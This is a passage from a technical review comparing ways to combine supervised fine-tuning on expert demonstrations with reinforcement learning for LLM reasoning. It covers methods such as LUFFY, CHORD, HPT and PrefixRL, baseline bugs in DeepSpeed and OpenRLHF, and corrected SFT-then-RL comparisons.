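The paper's headline gain for the first model is larger, at 6.4 points, but it is measured against the best earlier model from another group, which was trained on different data. The table's 4.6-point gain compares runs on the same problems. The choice of baseline matters more outside mathematics, where the headline gain is 6.2 points but the gain over the matching run is only 0.5. Comparisons with SFT baselines in this and similar papers need even more caution, because other researchers later corrected them.

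With RL alone, entropy fell almost to zero within about 200 updates, while with LUFFY it stayed higher throughout the run and sometimes rose. LUFFY's training reward dipped at first, as the model began to write longer solutions like DeepSeek-R1's, but later overtook that of RL alone. LUFFY helped most clearly on problems too hard for the starting model. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a harder set, reward fell to zero with RL alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. The Llama figures in the table come from an easier set, on which both methods could learn.

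Yan and colleagues also prove that the unshaped method converges. After $K$ updates, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is at most:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{w_{\max}}{K\,w_{\min}}}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the smoothness of the objective and the size of its gradients, and $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest importance weights. This guarantee is weak because a zero gradient only means that no small change would help, so the policy may still be poor. The bound is also loose when the model gives some expert tokens very low probability. If the weights range from 0.0001 to 1, the bound is 100 times as large as with equal weights.

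### Adding the two losses together

A more direct approach is to compute the SFT loss on demonstrations, compute the GRPO loss on rollouts, and minimize a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Constant weights on the demonstration loss have worked poorly. When Yan and colleagues added an ordinary SFT loss to reinforcement learning, average accuracy fell from 45.5% to 40.1%, and the answers grew even longer than the demonstrations. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried constant values of $\mu$ from 0.02 to 0.5 in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*. The larger values hurt performance, and the smallest brought no significant gain over reinforcement learning without the demonstrations.

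Their method, CHORD, has two versions. CHORD-μ lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates and then keeps it there, so training moves gradually from imitation to reinforcement learning. A separate SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which $\mu$ drops from 1 to 0 in one step. CHORD-φ keeps $\mu$ constant at 0.1 but multiplies each expert token's contribution to the SFT loss by:

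$$\phi = p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the expert's token. The weight is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is most uncertain whether the model will produce that token, and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

Zhang and colleagues arrived at this formula after two failures. With every expert token at full weight, entropy rose sharply, because the demonstrations disrupted the model's existing way of writing. With each token weighted by its probability, entropy collapsed, as in LUFFY without shaping. The weights below multiply the log-probability gradient, before any effect of $\mu$ or the advantage:

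| Model's probability for the expert's token | SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both methods give less weight to tokens that the model already expects, but they treat surprising ones differently. LUFFY gives a token with probability 0.01 about the same weight as one with probability 0.9, while CHORD-φ gives the less likely token a ninth of the other's weight. This may be because the methods were developed on different kinds of models. Yan and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which could learn much from surprising tokens. Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already been through post-training, and training on surprising tokens could disrupt their established behavior.

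They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the use of software tools, with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 tasks:

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 52.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 45.8% | 77.1% |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 43.3% | 77.6% |
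| CHORD-φ | 62.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 56.2% | 78.5% |

The gains in mathematics are large, but those in tool use are small, perhaps because GRPO could already find good answers there. CHORD-μ slightly lowered the general-knowledge score. It also made the model copy the wordiness of the expert, DeepSeek-R1. Its mathematics answers averaged 6,081 tokens, almost as many as the expert's 6,132, while CHORD-φ averaged 2,444 and GRPO 1,423. With CHORD-φ, entropy neither collapsed early nor jumped, and reward rose without the early dip seen with CHORD-μ.

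Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, use entropy itself to set the weights. Their loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,e^{-H}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{demo}} - 0.1\,e^{H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\right]$$

The second term is a reinforcement learning loss on the demonstrations, much like LUFFY's but without shaping. The last two terms raise the probability of the model's own correct answers $y^+$ and lower that of its wrong answers $y^-$. When the policy chooses evenly between two tokens, its entropy $H$ is 0.69, the SFT weight is 0.25 and the weight on its correct answers is 0.2. As entropy falls to zero, the SFT weight rises to 0.5 and the weight on correct answers falls to 0.1, so a policy that is losing variety learns more from the demonstrations and less from its own correct answers.

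On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SRFT averaged about 59% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. Entropy fell quickly under GRPO and stayed more stable under SRFT. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered SRFT's average by 4.0 points, and fixing the weight on correct answers at 1 lowered it by 2.9. Fu and colleagues attribute these drops to removing the weights' link to entropy, but 1 is also at least twice the highest value the SFT weight can take in SRFT. A smaller constant might have worked as well as the entropy-based weight.

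SRFT's advantage has also been hard to reproduce. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, wrote their own version because the official code was not public. On the same five benchmarks, their version averaged 49.9%, only one percentage point above their GRPO run.

### Switching by success rate

Problem difficulty helps explain the contradictory results for the SFT loss. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and another with SFT, each for 120 updates, and tested both on 1,000 questions. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the original model had answered correctly in at least three of eight attempts, while SFT did better on those the original model had never answered correctly. However, SFT also made the model fail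 some questions it could previously solve.

Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses demonstrations only for the hardest questions:

1. The model trains with GRPO as usual.
2. When all the rollouts for a question fail, the software adds the question and a correct expert solution to a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough solutions for a batch, the model takes one SFT step on them and then returns to GRPO.

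The SFT step includes an entropy bonus so that imitation does not restrict later exploration too much. SFT steps are frequent early in training and become rarer as the model fails fewer questions. The whole run used about 8,600 of the 46,000 available demonstrations. Ma and colleagues report an average of 52.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, 6.7 points above earlier models trained with RL alone.

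Lv and colleagues switch for each question immediately, without a buffer. In their method, hybrid post-training (HPT), the model samples eight rollouts and computes the share $P$ that are correct:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le \gamma\\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P > \gamma\end{cases}$$

For Qwen models, $\gamma = 0$, so the model imitates the expert through SFT only if all eight rollouts fail. A question that the model has a 10% chance of solving triggers SFT on 43% of visits, and one that it has a 50% chance of solving does so on only 0.4%. With $\gamma = 2/8$, the setting for Llama, a question with a 50% chance of being solved would trigger SFT on 14% of visits.

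Adding more imitation lowered average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 41.9% with $\gamma = 0$ to 38.7% with 1/8 and 39.0% with 2/8. Replacing the SFT loss with LUFFY's objective also lowered accuracy, to 38.1%. So full-strength SFT worked better than a softened version when demonstrations were used only after the model failed, even though full-strength SFT did harm when Yan and colleagues applied it to every problem.

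The table compares averages on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | GRPO | LUFFY | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.0% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Lv and colleagues took the first two Llama figures from the LUFFY paper, so the Llama row doesn't compare matching runs. The middle row shows how much such results depend on who runs the experiment. Yan and colleagues found that LUFFY improved the 1.5-billion-weight model by 8.0 points, but Lv and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.7, mainly because in their experiments LUFFY scored lower and the run without demonstrations scored higher. The result for the 7-billion-weight model replicated better.

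HPT kept the model's entropy higher than GRPO did throughout training. It also had the highest coverage overall when Lv and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per question on three benchmarks, so it did more than sharpen the model's existing answers. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with HPT solved 58 that the GRPO version missed and missed 15 that the GRPO version solved.

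Lv and colleagues argue that SFT and reinforcement learning do not conflict, because both improve a single objective:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \mu\,\text{KL}\left(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Differentiating the first term gives the policy gradient, and differentiating the second gives $\mu$ times the SFT update. If every demonstration earns full reward, a policy that matched $\pi_\beta$ exactly would be optimal for both terms. During training, however, their gradients can still point in different directions, which is why the choice of weights matters so much in practice.

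Keeping an SFT loss during reinforcement learning could also limit language drift. HPT provides less of this protection as the model improves, because the model stops imitating the expert on a question once it no longer fails that question.

### Starting from part of an expert solution

The UFT theorem shows why partial solutions can greatly reduce the exploration needed, but it concerns an idealized learner. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea through a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning, called Prefix-RFT. Seven of the eight rollouts start from the problem as usual, while the eighth starts with the opening of a DeepSeek-R1 solution and the model writes the rest. The finished answer joins the group, so the opening gets the same advantage as the continuation.

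The opening given to the model has a random length. The minimum length falls from 95% of the solution to 5% over 500 updates, so the model gradually has to write more of the solution itself. A version that drew lengths from the full range throughout training did worse on every benchmark.

An expert's correct opening can be penalized when the model continues it incorrectly. If two ordinary rollouts succeed and the continuation fails, the whole answer gets an advantage of −0.58, including the expert's steps. LUFFY avoids this by using complete, correct demonstrations, but these give the model no practice in finishing a solution.

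Prefix-RFT updates only the 20% of tokens in the opening where the policy's entropy is highest. At these tokens, the model's probability is spread over several possible continuations, so learning from them is less likely to disrupt it. When Huang and colleagues raised the share to 50% or 80%, accuracy fell and training became less stable, and at 80% the model quickly began to copy the length of the demonstrations. Choosing 20% of tokens at random only delayed this copying, and choosing those with the lowest entropy was worse.

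On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prefix-RFT averaged 50.8% on the usual six benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for RL alone. ReLIFT reached 47.8% in the same comparison, a much smaller gain than one would expect from its own headline figure. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Prefix-RFT reached 41.0% and RL alone 30.0%. Prefix-RFT didn't need many demonstrations or a strong expert, as it still reached 37.6% with only 450 demonstrations and 39.8% with demonstrations from a model the same size as the student.

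Huang and colleagues also measured how well each trained model predicted the demonstrations. During RL alone, the average SFT loss rose from 0.67 to 0.81 while accuracy improved, so the model improved by moving away from the expert. The loss ended at 0.35 after SFT and 0.45 after Prefix-RFT. This conflict between matching the demonstrations and improving accuracy is understated in the argument for a single objective.

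Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, go further and don't train on the expert's tokens at all. Their method, PrefixRL, treats the opening as part of the question:

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \sum_{(x,\,z)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,z)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the opening of a correct solution to problem $x$. The first sum is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second covers problems with an opening attached. The model learns only from text it wrote itself, so the openings can come from a very different source without destabilizing the update. Setlur and colleagues prove that if some policy in the model's class can reproduce all the correct solutions, any policy that is best for the combined objective is also best for the original problems.

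The solutions in their main experiments came from the starting model itself, which sampled answers to each problem until one was correct. These aren't demonstrations in the usual sense, but they serve the same purpose on problems that the model almost never solves. The theory also says something about how difficulty matters. For an idealized version of the method, the gap to the best policy after $T$ updates is at most of the order of:

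$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}} + \text{estimation error}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the policy that produced the correct solutions. If $\mu$ is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that are correct. The divergence is 6.9 when one answer in a thousand is correct and 13.8 when one in a million is. The harder problem therefore needs only about twice as many updates, although finding the first correct solution still takes a thousand times as many samples.

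To test PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues selected 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model, already trained on reasoning demonstrations, had failed in all of 512 attempts. For each problem, they made three openings containing 40% to 80% of a correct solution. They compared PrefixRL with alternatives that included ordinary reinforcement learning, LUFFY and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using the same total computation and counting the search for correct solutions. When the model was given the training problems without openings, its accuracy was 45 percentage points higher with PrefixRL than with the best alternative. The gain was 30 points for Qwen3-4B. On three sets of new competition problems, PrefixRL beat the alternatives by more than 10 points.

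The model trained only on problems with openings, but it also got better at solving problems without them. An idealized learner with a separate score for every situation could not do this, because it would never have practiced the first steps. A real network uses the same weights to begin and finish a solution, so learning to finish one changes how it begins. The model also did more than copy the strategy it had seen. On one problem, about 90% of its answers initially relied on the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did many of the openings. Training reduced this share and favored an approach using a theorem of Dirichlet, which at first had appeared in less than 2% of answers.

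PrefixRL preserved most of the model's entropy. SFT on the same solutions reduced entropy sharply, and entropy later dropped as low as 0.01 during reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's updates were also less noisy than those of ordinary reinforcement learning, partly because the model had less text to write after a long opening. Training directly on the solutions with importance weights was much noisier and produced a sudden jump in the gradient norm. Demonstrations can therefore add a numerical problem if the model has to learn from tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

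### Rewarding similarity to expert steps

Deng, Hsu and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, published a different approach in October 2025, in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They cut each expert solution into steps and turn every step into a separate exercise. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons in its own words, and writes the next step. The reward compares only that step with the expert's:

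$$r = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of characters that match, in order, and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two steps. If the expert's step has 100 characters, the model's has 80, and 60 match, the reward is $120/180$, or about 0.67. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which no rollout gets the step completely right, as long as some are closer than others. The reward does not directly score the reasoning before the step, so the model can reach the expert's conclusion through its own reasoning.

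The weakness of this reward is that similar text can have a different meaning. If the expert wrote "The sum is 17", then the incorrect "The sum is 18" scores 0.92, while the correct "We get 17" scores less than 0.5. The reward also favors one wording of each step, so it does not directly prevent a loss of variety. Its errors should matter less if the model is then trained on final answers, since a checker would reject the wrong sum.

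Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems. Their method scored about 3 percentage points higher on average than the alternatives, including reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Adding that kind of reinforcement learning after their method gave the best results, raising the gain to about 3.7 points. In software engineering, a coding model with 7 billion weights trained with their method repaired 14.8% of the bugs in a test where it was given the files to edit, compared with 8.4% for a model trained by SFT.

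## Should demonstrations come before reinforcement learning or be mixed into it?

For mathematics, the best evidence favors SFT-then-RL, a full stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations followed by a separate stage of reinforcement learning. With SFT done properly, this older recipe outperformed mixed-policy methods, which mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning, on mathematics. Several of those methods seemed better in 2025, but they were compared with SFT runs weakened by software bugs or poor settings. The case for mixing is stronger when developers want to preserve abilities that reinforcement learning would otherwise erode.

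### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the problem to DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A batch of demonstrations is often too big for a chip's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then makes one update. To save more memory, some developers move the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, from the graphics chip to the ordinary processor. In that setup, DeepSpeed gave the optimizer only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches, the model would learn from only an eighth of the demonstrations, and the software would report no error. The bug had been there since September 2024.

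The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework that uses DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch contains 1,000 answer tokens and another contains 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as each token in the second. This is harmless in pre-training, where every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

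Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, then compared the results with veRL, a framework that had neither. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT alone:

| Software | Average |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3% |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| veRL | 53.8% |

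The mixed-policy methods run in veRL, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with. The bug shouldn't affect the mixed-policy methods' reported gains over reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

The evidence is more direct for some methods than for others. LUFFY used the faulty software for its SFT baseline, and Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. ReLIFT used another framework that can trigger the same bug, but its exact configuration hasn't been released, and HPT gives few details. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. Limozin and colleagues' SFT model averaged 48.3% with SRFT's settings and 53.8% with the usual ones, which cuts SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

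### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then trained models with SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO, using the same 46,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions as the mixed-policy papers. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the other scores from the original papers. The middle column covers science and general knowledge, which the training data did not include.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
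|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY (rerun) | 46.3% | 58.0% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |

In mathematics, SFT-then-RL beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 points on Llama. On Llama, SFT alone beat every mixed-policy method. The reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT used only one random seed each, and LUFFY scored 3.8 points below its published average of 50.1%. But even that published average is lower than corrected SFT's score.

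The training curves suggest why the gap is so large on Llama, which saw much less mathematics in pre-training than Qwen2.5-Math. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems when reinforcement learning began, so most groups of rollouts contained something to learn from. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Both methods give the model demonstrations but spend most of their computation on rollouts, from which a weak model learns very little. A separate SFT stage lets the model learn the basics before developers spend computation on rollouts.

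The Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT are less comparable because those papers used a simpler prompt, though this difference is unlikely to account for 22 points. The methods' developers thought Llama couldn't follow the full prompt, but it did so without difficulty after correct SFT.

SRFT was still ahead outside mathematics, at 62.5% against 59.9%. Nobody reran it for this comparison, and Lv and colleagues had already failed to reproduce its advantage in mathematics, so this lead needs an independent check. Leaving out the reinforcement learning stage would be a mistake, however, because SFT alone scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as random guessing on its four-option questions, and reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6%.

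### How much computation the separate stages need

The 500-step run is expensive. Limozin and colleagues estimate that training on a token takes about 6 operations per weight, and that a rollout takes 8 because the model must also generate it. By that rule, their SFT stage used $2.43 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning add $1.20 \times 10^{19}$, so 500 steps would add about $12 \times 10^{19}$:

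| Method | Operations ($10^{19}$) | Mathematics average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.4 | 52.2% |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 3.6 | 55.6% |
| LUFFY | 6.7 | 46.3% |
| ReLIFT | 8.8 | 48.8% |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | about 14.5 | 57.0% |

The full run therefore used roughly twice as much computation as LUFFY, and the claim that SFT-then-RL uses less computation applies only to the 50-step version. That version is the more impressive result, because it scored only 1.4 points lower than the full run in mathematics and 0.7 lower elsewhere, and still beat every mixed-policy method in mathematics.

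A stage this short also leaves less time for training–inference mismatch to build up. But the 50-step version used a learning rate five times higher than the full run's, and larger updates make the mismatch grow faster. Limozin and colleagues didn't measure the mismatch, so the net effect on stability is unknown.

### Does mixing help after a proper SFT stage?

Mixed-policy methods aim to replace SFT-then-RL with a single stage, so their developers mostly started from models that had not gone through that SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixing might still help after SFT, which they did not test. They also trained only on mathematics, with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. The mixed-policy developers do not seem to have published a reply.

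PrefixRL succeeded with a Llama model already trained on reasoning demonstrations, which is some evidence that mixing can help at that stage. But its training problems were exceptionally hard, and partial solutions should help most on hard problems. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SRFT failed to train stably from a thoroughly trained SFT model on a more ordinary set of problems.

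Limozin and colleagues' main tables also have no run of reinforcement learning alone, so they compare ways of using demonstrations but don't show how much demonstrations add to RL. The LUFFY paper allows a rough estimate, because it reports an average of 45.5% for RL alone with the same base model, problems and benchmarks. Limozin and colleagues' SFT-then-RL run scored 11.5 points higher. Part of that gap may come from differences in setup, since LUFFY's score differed by several points between the two papers.

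### A comparison that includes RL alone

Ding and colleagues compared all four options: SFT alone, RL alone, mixed-policy training and SFT-then-RL. They split a model's final score into what SFT achieves and what reinforcement learning can still add, which they call plasticity. For a model that scores $P_{\text{SFT}}$ after SFT, they fit a curve to its score after an amount $x$ of reinforcement learning computation (leaving out a small offset):

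$$P(x) = P_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{SFT}}}{1 + (C/x)^B}$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited computation, and plasticity is $A - P_{\text{SFT}}$. The constant $C$ is the computation needed for half the gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model scores 76 after SFT and has a ceiling of 86, with $B = 1$. It would reach 81 after $C$ units of computation and 85 after $9C$. The ceiling is therefore an extrapolation and can lie well above any score the researchers measured.

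Qwen2.5-7B was trained on up to 889,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. RL alone and the mixed-policy methods learned fastest. Several of them reached about 71.5 points within 25 exaFLOPs ($2.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations), while SFT reached 69.8 with the same compute. But they soon leveled off, with estimated ceilings of 74.3 for RL alone and 72.7 for the mixed-policy method LUFFY. SFT kept improving to 76.9, and RL after it raised the score to 78.1. About 61% of the test problems were grade-school mathematics, which limits how much the methods' scores can differ.

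The comparison gave SFT far more demonstrations, since RL alone and the mixed-policy methods trained on only 37,000 problems. Ding and colleagues report that those methods did worse when trained on the full set. According to the paper's repository, the version of *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* accepted at ACL 2026 adds a comparison on all 889,000 examples, and SFT-then-RL again came out ahead.

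Results for Llama-3.2-3B, which could solve almost nothing at first, suggest that the number of demonstrations isn't the whole explanation:

| Training | Demonstrations | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3 |
| RL alone | 0 | 2.2 |
| LUFFY | 37,000 | 8.5 |
| HPT | 37,000 | 12.2 |
| SFT | 1,000 | 24.0 |
| SFT | 102,000 (hard problems) | 55.3 |
| SFT | 889,000 | 67.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 889,000 | 68.7 |

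This model improved more from SFT on a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations than from mixed-policy training on 37,000. For a model this weak, nearly all of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the final score only to 70.1, even with better clipping, although Ding and colleagues stopped these runs after 200 steps.

The ranking of the mixed-policy methods also depended on the base model. HPT beat the other reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that most mixed-policy papers use, but did worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. SRFT's scores fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of reinforcement learning alone. Mixed-policy training may keep entropy higher, but this doesn't guarantee a stable run.

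### When to switch to reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues base their advice on validation loss, which is the SFT loss on demonstrations held out from training. It falls as the model learns, then rises when the model starts to memorize its training examples. They recommend switching to reinforcement learning once the loss is within 2% of its minimum. They call a rise of 2% to 10% above the minimum mild overfitting and anything higher severe.

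On the full dataset, switching to reinforcement learning after 70 exaFLOPs of SFT gave an estimated ceiling of 81.1, while switching after 1,048 exaFLOPs gave 85.7. (Both are higher than the 78.1 above because they are extrapolated and come from an improved reinforcement learning recipe.) The longer SFT stage took about 29 times as much computation as Limozin and colleagues' entire 50-step pipeline. That is a lot of computation for 4.6 points, so a developer with limited compute might reasonably switch earlier.

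Starting reinforcement learning too late was harmful when the data was easy. With 102,000 solutions to easy problems, models overfit severely and the performance ceiling fell rapidly, because reinforcement learning could no longer add much. Larger datasets delayed this problem. SFT on 1,000 demonstrations reached 73.8 points with only 2.3 exaFLOPs, while SFT on the full set needed 175 exaFLOPs to reach the same score. But reinforcement learning could then add an average of 9.4 points to models trained on the full set, 5.7 more than to models trained on the small one. Harder problems also raised the ceiling, though by less than extra data did.

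Other studies confirm that the SFT model with the best score is often a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) tried reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the demonstrations. The runs that started after 1 and 16 passes both collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the 16-pass model was more accurate than the 8-pass model, but its training–inference mismatch was about five times as large. So too much SFT can make numerical instability worse.

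Loss of entropy is another reason to stop SFT early. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trains 3-billion-weight models on the mathematics of wireless signals, reinforcement learning from the last SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one. The researchers attribute this to a policy that followed the format and answer patterns of the demonstrations too closely to explore. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), finds across the field that many passes through the data help when SFT is the last stage but may hurt when reinforcement learning follows.

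A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning can be a very misleading guide to its accuracy afterward. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared two ways of adding data without written-out reasoning to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 71% on AIME 2024 when this data was added in a separate stage, but only 46% when it was mixed with the reasoning demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, the mixed version was clearly better. Running a short trial of reinforcement learning from several checkpoints would therefore be safer than picking the one with the highest score.

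Developers can also change the SFT stage. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the misleading scores to the difference between the demonstrations and the text that the model will later write itself. Its method, PEAR, uses importance sampling to weight each part of a demonstration in the SFT loss. After reinforcement learning, models that had started with PEAR had up to a 30-point higher chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem within eight attempts than models that had started with ordinary SFT.

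### Does each stage undo the other?

Large developers often repeat the two stages. Verma points out that the Qwen3 models, like DeepSeek-R1, went through two rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. Repeating the stages would be wasteful if each one destroyed what the previous one had achieved, and *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that some loss is unavoidable in either order.

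Their first theorem is about SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It assumes that SFT has matched the distribution of demonstrations exactly, and that reinforcement learning then finds the exact optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that ties the policy to the SFT model. The SFT loss then rises by:

$$C_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right] \ge 0$$

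The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Suppose half of the demonstrations are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other half are wrong and earn 0. With $\beta = 1$, reinforcement learning raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, and the SFT loss rises by 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy reaches 99.995% and the loss rises by 4.3.

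In this example the loss rises because the model has stopped imitating wrong answers, which is an improvement. If every demonstration earns the same reward, $C_1$ is zero. The theorem therefore shows that reinforcement learning makes the model worse at imitating the demonstrations, but not that it makes the model less accurate. The Prefix-RFT experiments had already shown that imitation and accuracy do not always improve or worsen together.

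The second theorem reverses the order and concerns reward, so it would matter more in practice. If $J$ is the average reward, then:

$$J(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - a\lambda$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy after reinforcement learning, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same policy after further SFT. The number $a$ is the minimum amount that SFT moves the policy, measured by KL divergence, and $\lambda$ is the minimum reward lost per unit of movement. But the proof assumes nearly what it concludes, because it requires $\lambda$ to be positive, meaning that every move away from $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ lowers reward.

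This assumption can fail when a question has two correct answers. If the policy gives one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%, SFT could change the split to 50/50, a KL divergence of 0.51, without changing the reward. In practice, reinforcement learning also stops short of the optimum, so good demonstrations can still raise the reward.

Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by training it to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the SFT loss rose immediately and ended above the original model's. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, accuracy fell to about 67%, below the 69% the model had scored before either stage. SFT can therefore undo gains from reinforcement learning, but a test of one model on one task can't show that it always does.

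Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the two methods as one joint optimization problem. The theorems don't show that joint training would do better, since it involves a trade-off between the same two objectives. In the corrected comparison on mathematics, the joint methods did worse.

### The case for mixing

Some of the best evidence for mixing comes from Song and colleagues, who trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on reasoning puzzles. In the staged version, the models learned from general text, then from worked solutions, then by reinforcement learning. In the "unified" version, worked solutions were part of the data from late in pre-training until the end of reinforcement learning.

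With the same number of reinforcement learning updates, the best unified models were more accurate than the best staged ones, even on puzzles larger than any in training. The staged reference model had scored higher on the basic puzzles before reinforcement learning, so this is another case where choosing by the early score would have been wrong. The results were closer at equal total computation, with staged training more accurate at intermediate budgets and unified training more accurate at the smallest and the larger ones.

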